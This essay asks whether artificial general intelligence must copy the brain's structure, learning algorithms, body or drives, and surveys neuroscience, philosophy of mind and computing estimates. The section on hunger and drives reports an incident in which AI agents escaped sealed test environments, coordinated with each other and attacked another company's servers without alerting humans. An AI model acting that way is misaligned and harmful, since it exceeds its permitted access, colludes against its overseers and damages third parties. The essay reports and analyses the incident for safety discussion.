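If intelligence is a matter of abilities, a system's input-output behaviour determines whether it is intelligent. Steven Byrnes's plan is to copy the brain's learning algorithms and run them on a computer, while whole brain emulation aims to copy the brain's causal organisation.

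Two circuits can produce the same behaviour but differ in causal organisation. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both quiet, and they are active in half of all trials. In one possible circuit, outside signals reach only A, and A switches on B. In another, each area receives its own independent outside signal in 29 percent of trials, and whichever area gets one switches on the other. The chance that at least one signal arrives is then also 50 percent, so nobody could tell the two circuits apart by watching. An experimenter could tell them apart by silencing B, which would leave A active in 50 percent of trials in the one-way circuit but only 29 percent in the two-way circuit.

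Researchers in Lausanne and Vienna tried this on a larger scale in 2025. They simulated two circuits of 500 spiking neurons, one with feedback from area B to area A and one without, whose normal activity was almost identical. They then trained artificial networks to reproduce recordings from each circuit. In the standard networks, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The biologically constrained networks used spiking neurons, made each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory, and kept inhibitory connections within each area, roughly as in the cortex.

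The standard networks matched the ordinary recordings better than the constrained networks did. But when the team switched area B on or off without further training, the standard networks' predictions of the change in the share of active trials were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks. Silencing B made area A active in every trial in the standard networks, although it had little or no effect on A in the original circuits.

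The team repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after a touch to the whiskers. They trained networks of 1,500 neurons on data from six areas of cortex, then used them to predict how briefly shutting down one area would affect the licking. Other researchers had already done that experiment in live mice, using light to silence the areas. Again, the standard networks fitted the normal trials better, but the constrained ones predicted the effects of the shutdowns better, with an average error of 16 percentage points. The constrained model still underestimated the importance of three of the six areas.

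Most of the improvement came from making each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory and keeping inhibition short-range. Spikes made no significant difference. The team thinks the two constraints mattered because the light acts on particular cell types, and accepts that much larger datasets might help standard networks catch up.

This is good evidence that a model must include some biology to predict what an intervention will do to a brain. People who design drugs or implants need those predictions, but AI developers usually don't, because a machine can be useful without failing the way a mouse does when part of its cortex is switched off. The experiment did not test whether biological constraints make a network better at any task. Its result does matter to developers who want a system to behave like a person in unfamiliar situations, because a close match in familiar situations guarantees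 very little about unfamiliar ones.

### How demanding the brain's functions are

Philosophers who write about multiple realizability often assume that neurons have a simple job, such as passing on spikes. Cao thinks this makes the brain look much easier to replace than it is. There was no evolutionary pressure to keep the brain's information processing separate from the processes that keep it alive, so the two have become entangled. Cells use ATP for energy, for example, but it also acts as a signal between neurons. Nitric oxide carries signals too, and it passes straight through cell membranes. Seth points out that a silicon replacement would need to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. He adds that spikes do more than carry signals, since some seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals.

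Cao concludes that a function limits which materials can perform it. In one of her examples, being greyish-pink isn't part of what a brain does, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate is impossible in practice.

This is a strong argument about causal organisation, and it counts against brain emulation more than other kinds of AI. An emulation has to reproduce the interactions inside the brain, while a system with a different design only has to perform the tasks. Cao's doubts concern reproducing the whole collection of states and processes in a normal mind. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where researchers have already had striking successes. General intelligence lies somewhere between the two, since it covers a huge range of abilities but doesn't require a normal mind.

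Defenders of emulation can reply that a copy only needs to be approximately right. A popular thought experiment replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so the person goes on talking as usual. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects that no chip would do *exactly* the same thing. A response might come a millisecond late, and small differences would add up as the replacement went on. David Chalmers, who developed the thought experiment, answers much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that errors within the brain's own noise don't matter. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also keep changing in response to their own activity, so the differences compound.

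Chalmers has the stronger argument about abilities. Noise compounds in a living brain too, and people would still be intelligent if their neurons had fired slightly differently. The chips would cause trouble if their errors were all biased in the same direction, because a steady bias could push the brain into states that noise would never produce. Engineers could look for such a bias and correct it, though finding it might take a long time.

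Seth suggests making this dispute more empirical by testing whether brains have the scale separation that emulation relies on. Researchers can now measure how well they can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without its finer details, and could apply these measures to brains. The separation may be only partial, because evolution had no need to keep the levels apart.

### Rhythms, energy and mortal computation

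Godfrey-Smith's positive view concerns larger-scale brain activity. Besides sending spikes, brains produce slow electrical rhythms that spread over large areas as ions move back and forth across cell membranes. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) describes experiments on flies, which usually pay more attention to the larger of two objects. When researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more interesting, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the fly's brain synchronised with that object's flicker. This shows only that the rhythm is correlated with attention. Other researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronised in people, who then did better on memory tasks. This is better evidence that rhythms have a causal role.

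If so, a brain model that leaves out the rhythms might have a poor memory. But a computer can calculate a rhythm and its effects on the simulated neurons, and a machine with another design can store memories without any rhythm. Godfrey-Smith accepts that computers can model the rhythms, but argues that a model of a rhythm isn't a rhythm in the machine itself. He thinks this difference matters a great deal for felt experience and probably much less for intelligence.

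Another objection is that information processing is never really independent of its material, because every physical system that processes information needs energy, and how it gets and uses that energy depends on what it is made of. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A 2020 estimate put the power needed to run a network of the same size on ordinary computers at half a gigawatt, which is 25 million times as much and more than an animal could get from food.

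The energy figures explain why brains evolved as they did, and they are a good reason to build more efficient chips, but they don't show that a less efficient machine can't be intelligent. A data centre doesn't have to run on the food an animal can find, and an airliner is useful even though it burns far more fuel than a goose. Energy use would rule out a machine only if it needed more energy than anyone could supply. An atom-by-atom simulation of a brain certainly would, but a design that computes the same answers more efficiently may not.

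The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", which Seth uses to argue against the prospect of conscious AI, also starts from energy use. Ordinary computation is "immortal" because the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine and can outlast any of those machines. This reliability takes a lot of energy, because computers must constantly make sure that every 1 remains a 1. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations may depend on the particular tissue that performs them and end when it dies.

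An experiment by Adrian Thompson in the 1990s illustrates how a computation might depend on its physical implementation. Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips for various jobs. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges. Copying such a circuit's diagram to another chip would not have reliably reproduced its behavior.

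Mortal computation would be a problem for uploading, since a person's skills might not survive the move to new hardware. A simulation could still approximate a mortal computation, though Seth notes that an exact match isn't guaranteed. But mortal computation gives little reason to doubt that AGI is possible. An engineer can design an ordinary circuit that does the same job as one of Thompson's and works at any normal temperature. Immortal programs also have an advantage over brains, because developers can run thousands of copies of a program and give all of them what one has learned.

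### Searle and the brain simulator

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) made a well-known objection to the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

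One reply to Searle is directly relevant to brain emulation. Suppose the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. It then seems odd to say that the speaker understands Chinese and the simulation does not. Searle finds this a strange reply from supporters of AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the simulation with water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. A man opens and closes valves according to a rule book, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so the simulation must have copied the pattern of firing without the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

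Functionalists usually answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and pipes, not to the man alone. Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head, and would still understand nothing. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that nobody thinks the paper gives the man new powers, and that the claim is that the whole system has powers of its own. Neither side can prove its case by appealing to what seems obvious. A man who carried out the work of billions of neurons in his head would be so unlike anyone we know that our intuitions about him aren't very reliable.

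Whoever is right, Searle's Chinese room doesn't count against AGI defined by what a system can do. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so he grants the ability and disputes that it shows understanding. He also thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself for thought.

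Some people make the same objection by pointing out that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the usual answer, that a simulated calculator really does add. Intelligence, understood as ability, is like the calculator, because a proof is no less valid when a simulated mathematician produces it.

### Why consciousness is a separate question

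It is less clear whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as simulating a calculator produces real arithmetic, or would not, as simulating a hurricane produces no wind. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. Seth separates this from intelligence, which concerns what a system does, and thinks people confuse the two partly because humans have both. Alan Turing made a similar distinction in 1950, writing that consciousness is mysterious but that we needn't solve the mystery to answer his question about thinking machines.

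Seth criticises computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. A system might depend on how its parts work together, and not on computation alone. Digital computers follow steps in order, and only the order matters to the result. A brain also has electromagnetic fields, freely diffusing chemicals and precise timing, which a computer can approximate but need not have. Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim to have proved that conscious machines are impossible, and thinks they become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

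Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's earlier attempt to ground experience in metabolism fails, largely because of the way metabolism is divided into modules. *Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts Godfrey-Smith's criteria for the sake of argument but replies that some existing molecular machines already meet them, so a future AI built from such machines could be a candidate for sentience.

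None of these people needs to deny that an unconscious computer could do a person's job. Seth's position is compatible with AGI on ordinary chips and with the failure of every attempt to build it. He allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, in which case a machine without it would lack some human abilities, but he doesn't identify any such ability. If there is one, unconscious machines should keep failing at some task that people can manage. Such a failure would be hard to interpret, because a machine can also fail for lack of data, memory or a better design.

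## Whether AI needs the brain's design

Nothing in the idea of intelligence requires a brain, but it could still turn out that every design that works in practice resembles one. People who expect this make claims of very different strength:

1. AGI must copy the structure of a brain, with its particular cells and connections.
2. AGI can do without the structure but must use the brain's learning algorithms.
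3. AGI must share some general trait of animals, such as a body, innate drives or learning that continues throughout life.

Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others. For example, a language model can write good software without biological wiring, but this doesn't prove that a system could master everything people do without ever having a body.

### What AI took from neuroscience

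AI's basic component came from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. Their neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes AND if the threshold is 2, because both inputs must be on, and OR if the threshold is 1. Modern networks still add up inputs, but they allow any numbers and multiply each input by an adjustable weight. Training a network means changing its weights, much as neuroscientists think brains learn by changing the strength of synapses.

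McCulloch and Pitts's paper influenced ordinary computers too. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC computer had a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently like a brain, and The Transmitter notes that their paper was the only work the design cited.

Convolutional networks, whose design goes back to recordings from the visual cortex, slide one small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. If a row of pixels has the brightness values 2, 2, 2, 9, 9 and the filter subtracts each pixel from the next, the result is 0, 0, 7, 0, where the 7 marks the edge. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value, 7, so the network detects the edge without recording exactly where it is. Reusing the filter also saves a lot of weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 image needs 40,000 weights, and one such unit for every position would need 1.6 billion, whereas a 3-by-3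 filter needs nine. The cortex can't share weights this way, because each of its cells has its own synapses. Engineers took the idea of local features from biology and added weight sharing, which suits computers.

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, teaches a program to predict future rewards. At each step the program calculates a prediction error:

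δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the program predicts from a given situation, and γ is a number up to 1. The smaller γ is, the less later rewards count. The program then moves V(now) a little in the direction of the error. Suppose a light always comes on before a drop of juice worth 1, nothing predicts the light itself, and γ is 1.

| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
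|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found the same pattern. At first the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Later they fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead, and they went quiet when the expected juice didn't come. Sutton had drawn on psychologists' studies of animal learning, and the match with dopamine was found afterwards, so here the algorithm helped explain the neurons. The match isn't complete. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone claims it only for some dopamine neuron responses.

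Experience replay has a biological counterpart in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells there fire again in much the same order as during the run. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games also replayed past experience. It stored up to a million recent frames and trained on random samples of 32, because successive frames look almost alike and a network trained on them in order would tend to forget what it had learned earlier. The program, which also used a form of temporal-difference learning, beat an expert human player at three of the seven games tested. Marblestone thinks this was perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. But random sampling destroys the order that the rat's brain preserves, so the program copied little more than the general idea of replay.

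Neuroscience can easily get too much credit for ideas in AI. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists dropout among the ideas inspired by the brain and links it to the way synapses sometimes fail. Dropout switches off random units during training so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. But in 2014 its inventors, who included Geoffrey Hinton, gave a different motivation, the way sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) argues more generally that getting any network to work takes so much debugging and tuning that it is very hard to tell whether a brain-inspired idea succeeded because of the brain or because of the engineering. Researchers also rarely publish the brain-inspired ideas that failed.

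### What AI did without neuroscience

Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern networks, isn't based on anything biologists have seen neurons do. It works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 and then by a weight of 2, giving an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the error is −2. The correction signal for the second weight is the error times the value that reached that weight, −2 × 0.5 = −1. For the first weight, it is the error times the second weight times the input, −2 × 2 × 1 = −4.

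To adjust an early connection in a network, backpropagation requires the strengths of later ones. A synapse in a brain has no known way to detect the strengths of later synapses, and axons normally carry signals in only one direction. Brains may still do something similar. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights instead of the true ones, and their networks still learned. So backpropagation might approximate what brains do, although its developers derived it from calculus.

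The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is further from biology. To process a word, it scores how relevant each available word is, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Two words with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. AI researchers call this attention, but it has little to do with what psychologists mean by the word. Attention in a transformer also multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas a neuron's basic operation is closer to multiplying an activity by the strength of a synapse.

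Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, were more like brains because they kept a running internal state. That made them hard to train on long texts. If the error signal shrinks by 10 percent at each step backwards, only about 0.003 percent remains after 100 steps. A transformer avoids this problem by connecting every word directly to the others. It tracks word order by attaching a position label to each word, and it has no internal clock. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before answering without running a separate program.

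In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a particular kind of position label closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus. Such resemblances, found after the fact, might mean that some solutions are so good that they arise through both evolution and engineering. But they don't support the claim that AI needs neuroscience, since engineers developed the transformer without it.

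### Measuring the debt

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields. Duarte concludes that the link is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

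The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* lists two replies. The first is that citations may understate the influence of neuroscience, because people who moved between the fields also carried ideas with them. The second is that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. The first reply seems right for older ideas, since hardly anyone cites McCulloch and Pitts when they use an artificial neuron. It is less convincing for the past decade, when papers that borrowed a new idea from neuroscience would probably have cited its source.

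David Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, along with an appointment at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) interviews him about how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might meet again. It presents AI as more likely to help neuroscience in the short term, though neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

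Ideas borrowed from the brain can be useful to AI without being necessary. McCulloch and Pitts gave AI its basic unit decades early, but someone looking for an adjustable function with many parameters might well have arrived at something similar.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton made the best-known case against building this kind of knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that 70 years of AI research show a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use far more computing power, usually through search or learning, overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried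 to encode how people understand the game.

In 2020 Google researchers cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. With 1.3 million training images, the transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. After pretraining on about 300 million images, it did better. The convolutional network's structure, which was inspired by the visual cortex, made up for limited data and stopped being an advantage once there was enough.

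The bitter lesson counts more against copying the brain's circuits than against copying its learning algorithm. Copying the circuits would mean building in an enormous amount of structure, which Sutton advises against. A good learning algorithm, such as Sutton's own temporal-difference learning, is a general method that improves with more computing power. Someone could therefore accept the bitter lesson and still think that the brain's learning rule is better than the ones used in AI.

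### What systems without a brain's design can do

Large language models have improved quickly without spikes, neuromodulators or biological wiring. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. In 2019 the best model managed tasks of about two seconds. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

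Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem about products of factorials left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer checked the proof. AI systems have since solved much more famous open problems.

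Some abstract reasoning is possible without anything like a network of neurons. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solves puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples it has seen. It scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. This is only modest evidence that AI doesn't need the brain's design, because neural systems score far higher and Case and Danger took some of their principles from cognitive science.

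These language models learned from text that human brains produced, which may be why they learned so much so quickly. Defenders of brain-like design can point to this in reply. It makes human culture important to current AI, but it doesn't give the models a brain's design. And an answer to an open problem can't have been in the training text, even if the methods behind it were.

This record is evidence against the claim that AGI must copy the brain's structure, though it doesn't disprove the claim, since no existing system does everything people do. Systems with a very different structure now hold conversations, write programs and do original mathematics, all of which people have at various times thought might need something like a human brain. Defenders of the claim would need to name an ability that remains and explain why only a copied structure could provide it.

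### Learning and steering

The best argument that AI still needs something from the brain concerns training signals, which tell a system what to learn. Marblestone divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. Since 2016 he has argued that evolution probably gave the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

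He builds on Steven Byrnes's theory that a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, rewards a "learning subsystem" that includes the cortex. The steering subsystem can't reward only survival and reproduction, because those signals would come too late, after the animal had died or failed to mate. So it also rewards warmth, play and exploration. A LessWrong essay on the hypothalamus, *Book review*, compares such hardwired rules to the specific instructions that make a program do its particular job. If an animal is about to starve, for example, the rules lower its sex drive, raise its tolerance for pain and make eating more rewarding.

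Byrnes then has to explain how a hardwired circuit can respond to something it has no concept of, such as embarrassment in front of a colleague. He proposes what he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is one of his main examples:

1. A hardwired circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a little danger in a safe setting, such as tickling.
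2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
3. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. Years later, an awkward remark at dinner activates some of the same learned patterns, and the person laughs.

The hardwired circuit never learns what a dinner party is. It only receives a prediction that connects the new situation to an old reaction.

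Some biological evidence fits this picture. Chen and Macosko's *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports that deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. This is expected if evolution put its detailed instructions in the steering subsystem and left the rest to learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where flies learn associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, and the correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone admits that Byrnes's theory is far from proven in its details and that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

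Byrnes also predicts that language models won't scale to AGI, and that AI researchers will end up with the broad design that evolution produced. The learning part would build a model of the world, use it to try out actions before taking them, and keep updating the model.

The evidence that animals learn this way is much stronger than the evidence for the prediction about AI. Language models already learn from training signals that their developers choose. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions become the reward for the model. That network does roughly the job of a Thought Assessor, with the developers in place of the hypothalamus. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as verifying a proof or running tests on a program. Marblestone is probably right that better signals would help a lot,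 but they could come from engineers who know nothing about the hypothalamus. He also acknowledges that many AI researchers expect large language models to manage without continual learning or an explicit model of the world. If they are right, he says, AI safety researchers won't learn much from Byrnes's theory.

### Bodies and drives

Fellous and colleagues suggested that general intelligence needs a body. In 2023, Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and colleagues proposed measuring progress toward this with an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skillfully as its living counterpart. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They chose these skills because animals share them after more than 500 million years of evolution, whereas language and chess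 are recent and unique to humans. They thought AI had concentrated on the easier problems. People find mathematics hard because it is new to our species, while they find walking across a cluttered room easy because evolution had so long to perfect it.

The argument explains why robots have lagged so far behind chatbots. It also suggests that reasoning might depend on older skills, so a system without them would eventually fail even at reasoning. Recent progress in AI counts against that, because language models reached research mathematics while robots were still clumsy in an ordinary kitchen. A disembodied system might still miss something in work that needs a feel for physical objects. But if AGI means being able to do cognitive work, a machine could count as AGI and fail the beaver test badly.

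Zador has also argued that AI needs something like hunger. *What AI can learn from hunger* (Zador, 2026) starts from an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly sealed environments found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but carried on after another agent urged it to. A few agents withdrew, and almost none tried to alert a human.

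Zador calls this knowing without caring. By his functional definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes its behaviour. In animals, a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Hunger, for example, doesn't go away when a companion argues against it. Language models learn mainly from text, and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless, but Zador thinks this final training is easy to remove.

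This is quite a strong argument about safety, but it counts against the claim that AGI needs innate drives, because the agents broke out, coordinated and kept going for days without anything like hunger. They lacked a reliable reason to stop. Suri's *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* does make the claim about ability, arguing that machines won't work well in the physical world until they have motives of their own. Any system that acts needs some goal, but the goal can come from its user or its training, and nobody has shown that a robot would do physical tasks better if it had its own motives.

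### Data and energy

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded what children under four heard and found, in a 2017 study, that a child hears about 12,300 words a day from adults nearby. At that rate, a ten-year-old would have heard about 45 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table uses 0.75 words per token, 20 watts for a brain, and Meta's figure of 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts.

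| | Person | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for learning | 45 million by age ten | About 11.7 trillion | 260,000 |
| Energy for learning | 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years | About 21,600 megawatt-hours | 6,000 |

The gap in word counts between the model and a child is partly an artefact of the comparison, because no ten-year-old knows all the law, medicine and languages that the model learned. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch. The optic nerves carry perhaps two million bytes a second, or about 115 trillion bytes over the first 16,000 waking hours of life, which is more than the model's training text. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without sight, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

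Evolution is another possible explanation, and Zador has suggested that it could guide the built-in assumptions of AI systems. In *Anthony Zador outlines how he thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he also proposes using brain development to guide the order in which AI systems learn things. The human genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. That is enough for a learning rule, a rough layout and a good set of rewards, but not for the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. This is a decent argument for Byrnes's view, since it means that a fairly compact recipe exists that learns from far less text than current AI methods need.

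AI has narrowed the gap in training text for some skills. In the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the early teens. The best early entry did about as well as Llama 2 on a grammar test, though worse on broader language tests. Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. Large models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on trillions of words. Developers of the strongest 2026 models don't publish how much text they use, but nothing suggests that it is less than for earlier models. For general knowledge and reasoning, the gap has probably not narrowed.

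The energy gap has narrowed much more, at least for running trained models. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. A human brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so someone who takes a few minutes to write the same answer uses more energy on it. An agent doing a long task that needed as much computing as 1,000 such questions would use 240 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 12 hours. That is still in the same range as a person's working day. Simulating a whole brain on ordinary computers would take far more power, an estimated half gigawatt, but the agent doesn't have to simulate one.

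Training still takes thousands of times more energy than a human upbringing, but that energy is spread across all copies of a model. Neuromorphic chips might reduce energy use further. The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026) features the researcher Mihai Petrovici, who thinks such hardware can make both AI and brain simulations faster and less energy-intensive. If he is right, AI would benefit from a brain-like design, though it already works without one.

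### Which claims survive

Very little now supports the claim that AGI must copy a brain's structure. The claim would become plausible again if AI systems stopped improving at some kind of cognitive work despite more data and computing power, and a model with a brain's wiring then succeeded at that work while an equally trained model with scrambled wiring failed. No connectome model has come close to such a result on any task people would call thinking.

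The claim about learning algorithms is still open, but only in a form specific enough to be proved wrong. "The brain's learning algorithms" could mean only learning from rewards and prediction errors, which AI systems already do. Byrnes more narrowly means a system that plans with a learned model of the world and keeps updating itself as it works. His own example of a billion-dollar company provides a good test, because he would be wrong if a language model with fixed weights, trained by ordinary backpropagation, built one without human help. Defenders of the claim should say in advance which features count as brain-like, because otherwise they could call any successful system brain-like afterwards.

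A body is probably not necessary for most office work. The doubtful cases are jobs that require physical know-how but not hands, such as talking a beginner through the repair of an unfamiliar boiler. If a model that had never controlled a body could guide beginners as well as experienced workers do, across many trades, that would refute the claim that these jobs require a body.

The case that AI needs innate drives is stronger for trustworthiness than for capability. Zador's argument would fail if developers built agents that had no special system of drives but kept refusing harmful instructions for months, whatever other agents said to them.

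Lifelong learning is the most plausible requirement, because people take years to learn a profession and much of what they learn isn't written down. Current models mostly work around this by keeping notes and rereading them, while their weights stay the same. If a model with fixed weights could join a firm and, by taking notes, improve as much in a year as a good new employee would, then changing the weights during use isn't necessary. The model would still have to learn in some way, so lifelong learning would remain an ability AGI needs, but the requirement wouldn't involve how the brain learns.

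## What the dispute implies for forecasts

AGI forecasters use the brain in two ways. Some treat it as a design to copy, and ask when people will be able to scan a human brain and emulate it on a computer. Others estimate how much computing a brain does and ask when AI developers will have that much. The second method doesn't involve copying the brain, so someone who thinks emulation is hopeless can still use it.

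### How much computing a brain does

Early forecasters compared the brain with a single computer. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, made a much more careful estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. That number may be higher than necessary, just as a better-designed brick bridge might use fewer bricks than an old one.

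Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that adds up the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one such spike takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.
4. Working out whether a neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second, which also gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain.

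Simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron without branches takes roughly a million operations per second. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range. He also assumes that neuromodulators, glia and other signals add little to the total, even if they matter a lot to behaviour, because most of them are slower or less precise than spikes. Using the network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate one cortical neuron would raise the total to about 10²¹ operations per second, while the much smaller neuron model of 2023 would lower it to a few times 10¹⁷.

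Carlsmith checked this range against several other methods.

| Starting point | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate for the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| An image-recognition network, compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Traffic between neurons, compared with traffic inside supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
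| The least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

The two retina estimates differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, although scientists understand the retina better than almost any other neural tissue. The visual cortex estimate depends on what share of the cortex's capacity is used to recognise images, and Carlsmith calls his numbers for this "very made-up". The energy limit holds only if the brain erases at least one bit per operation, as ordinary computers do, but the brain may not do this.

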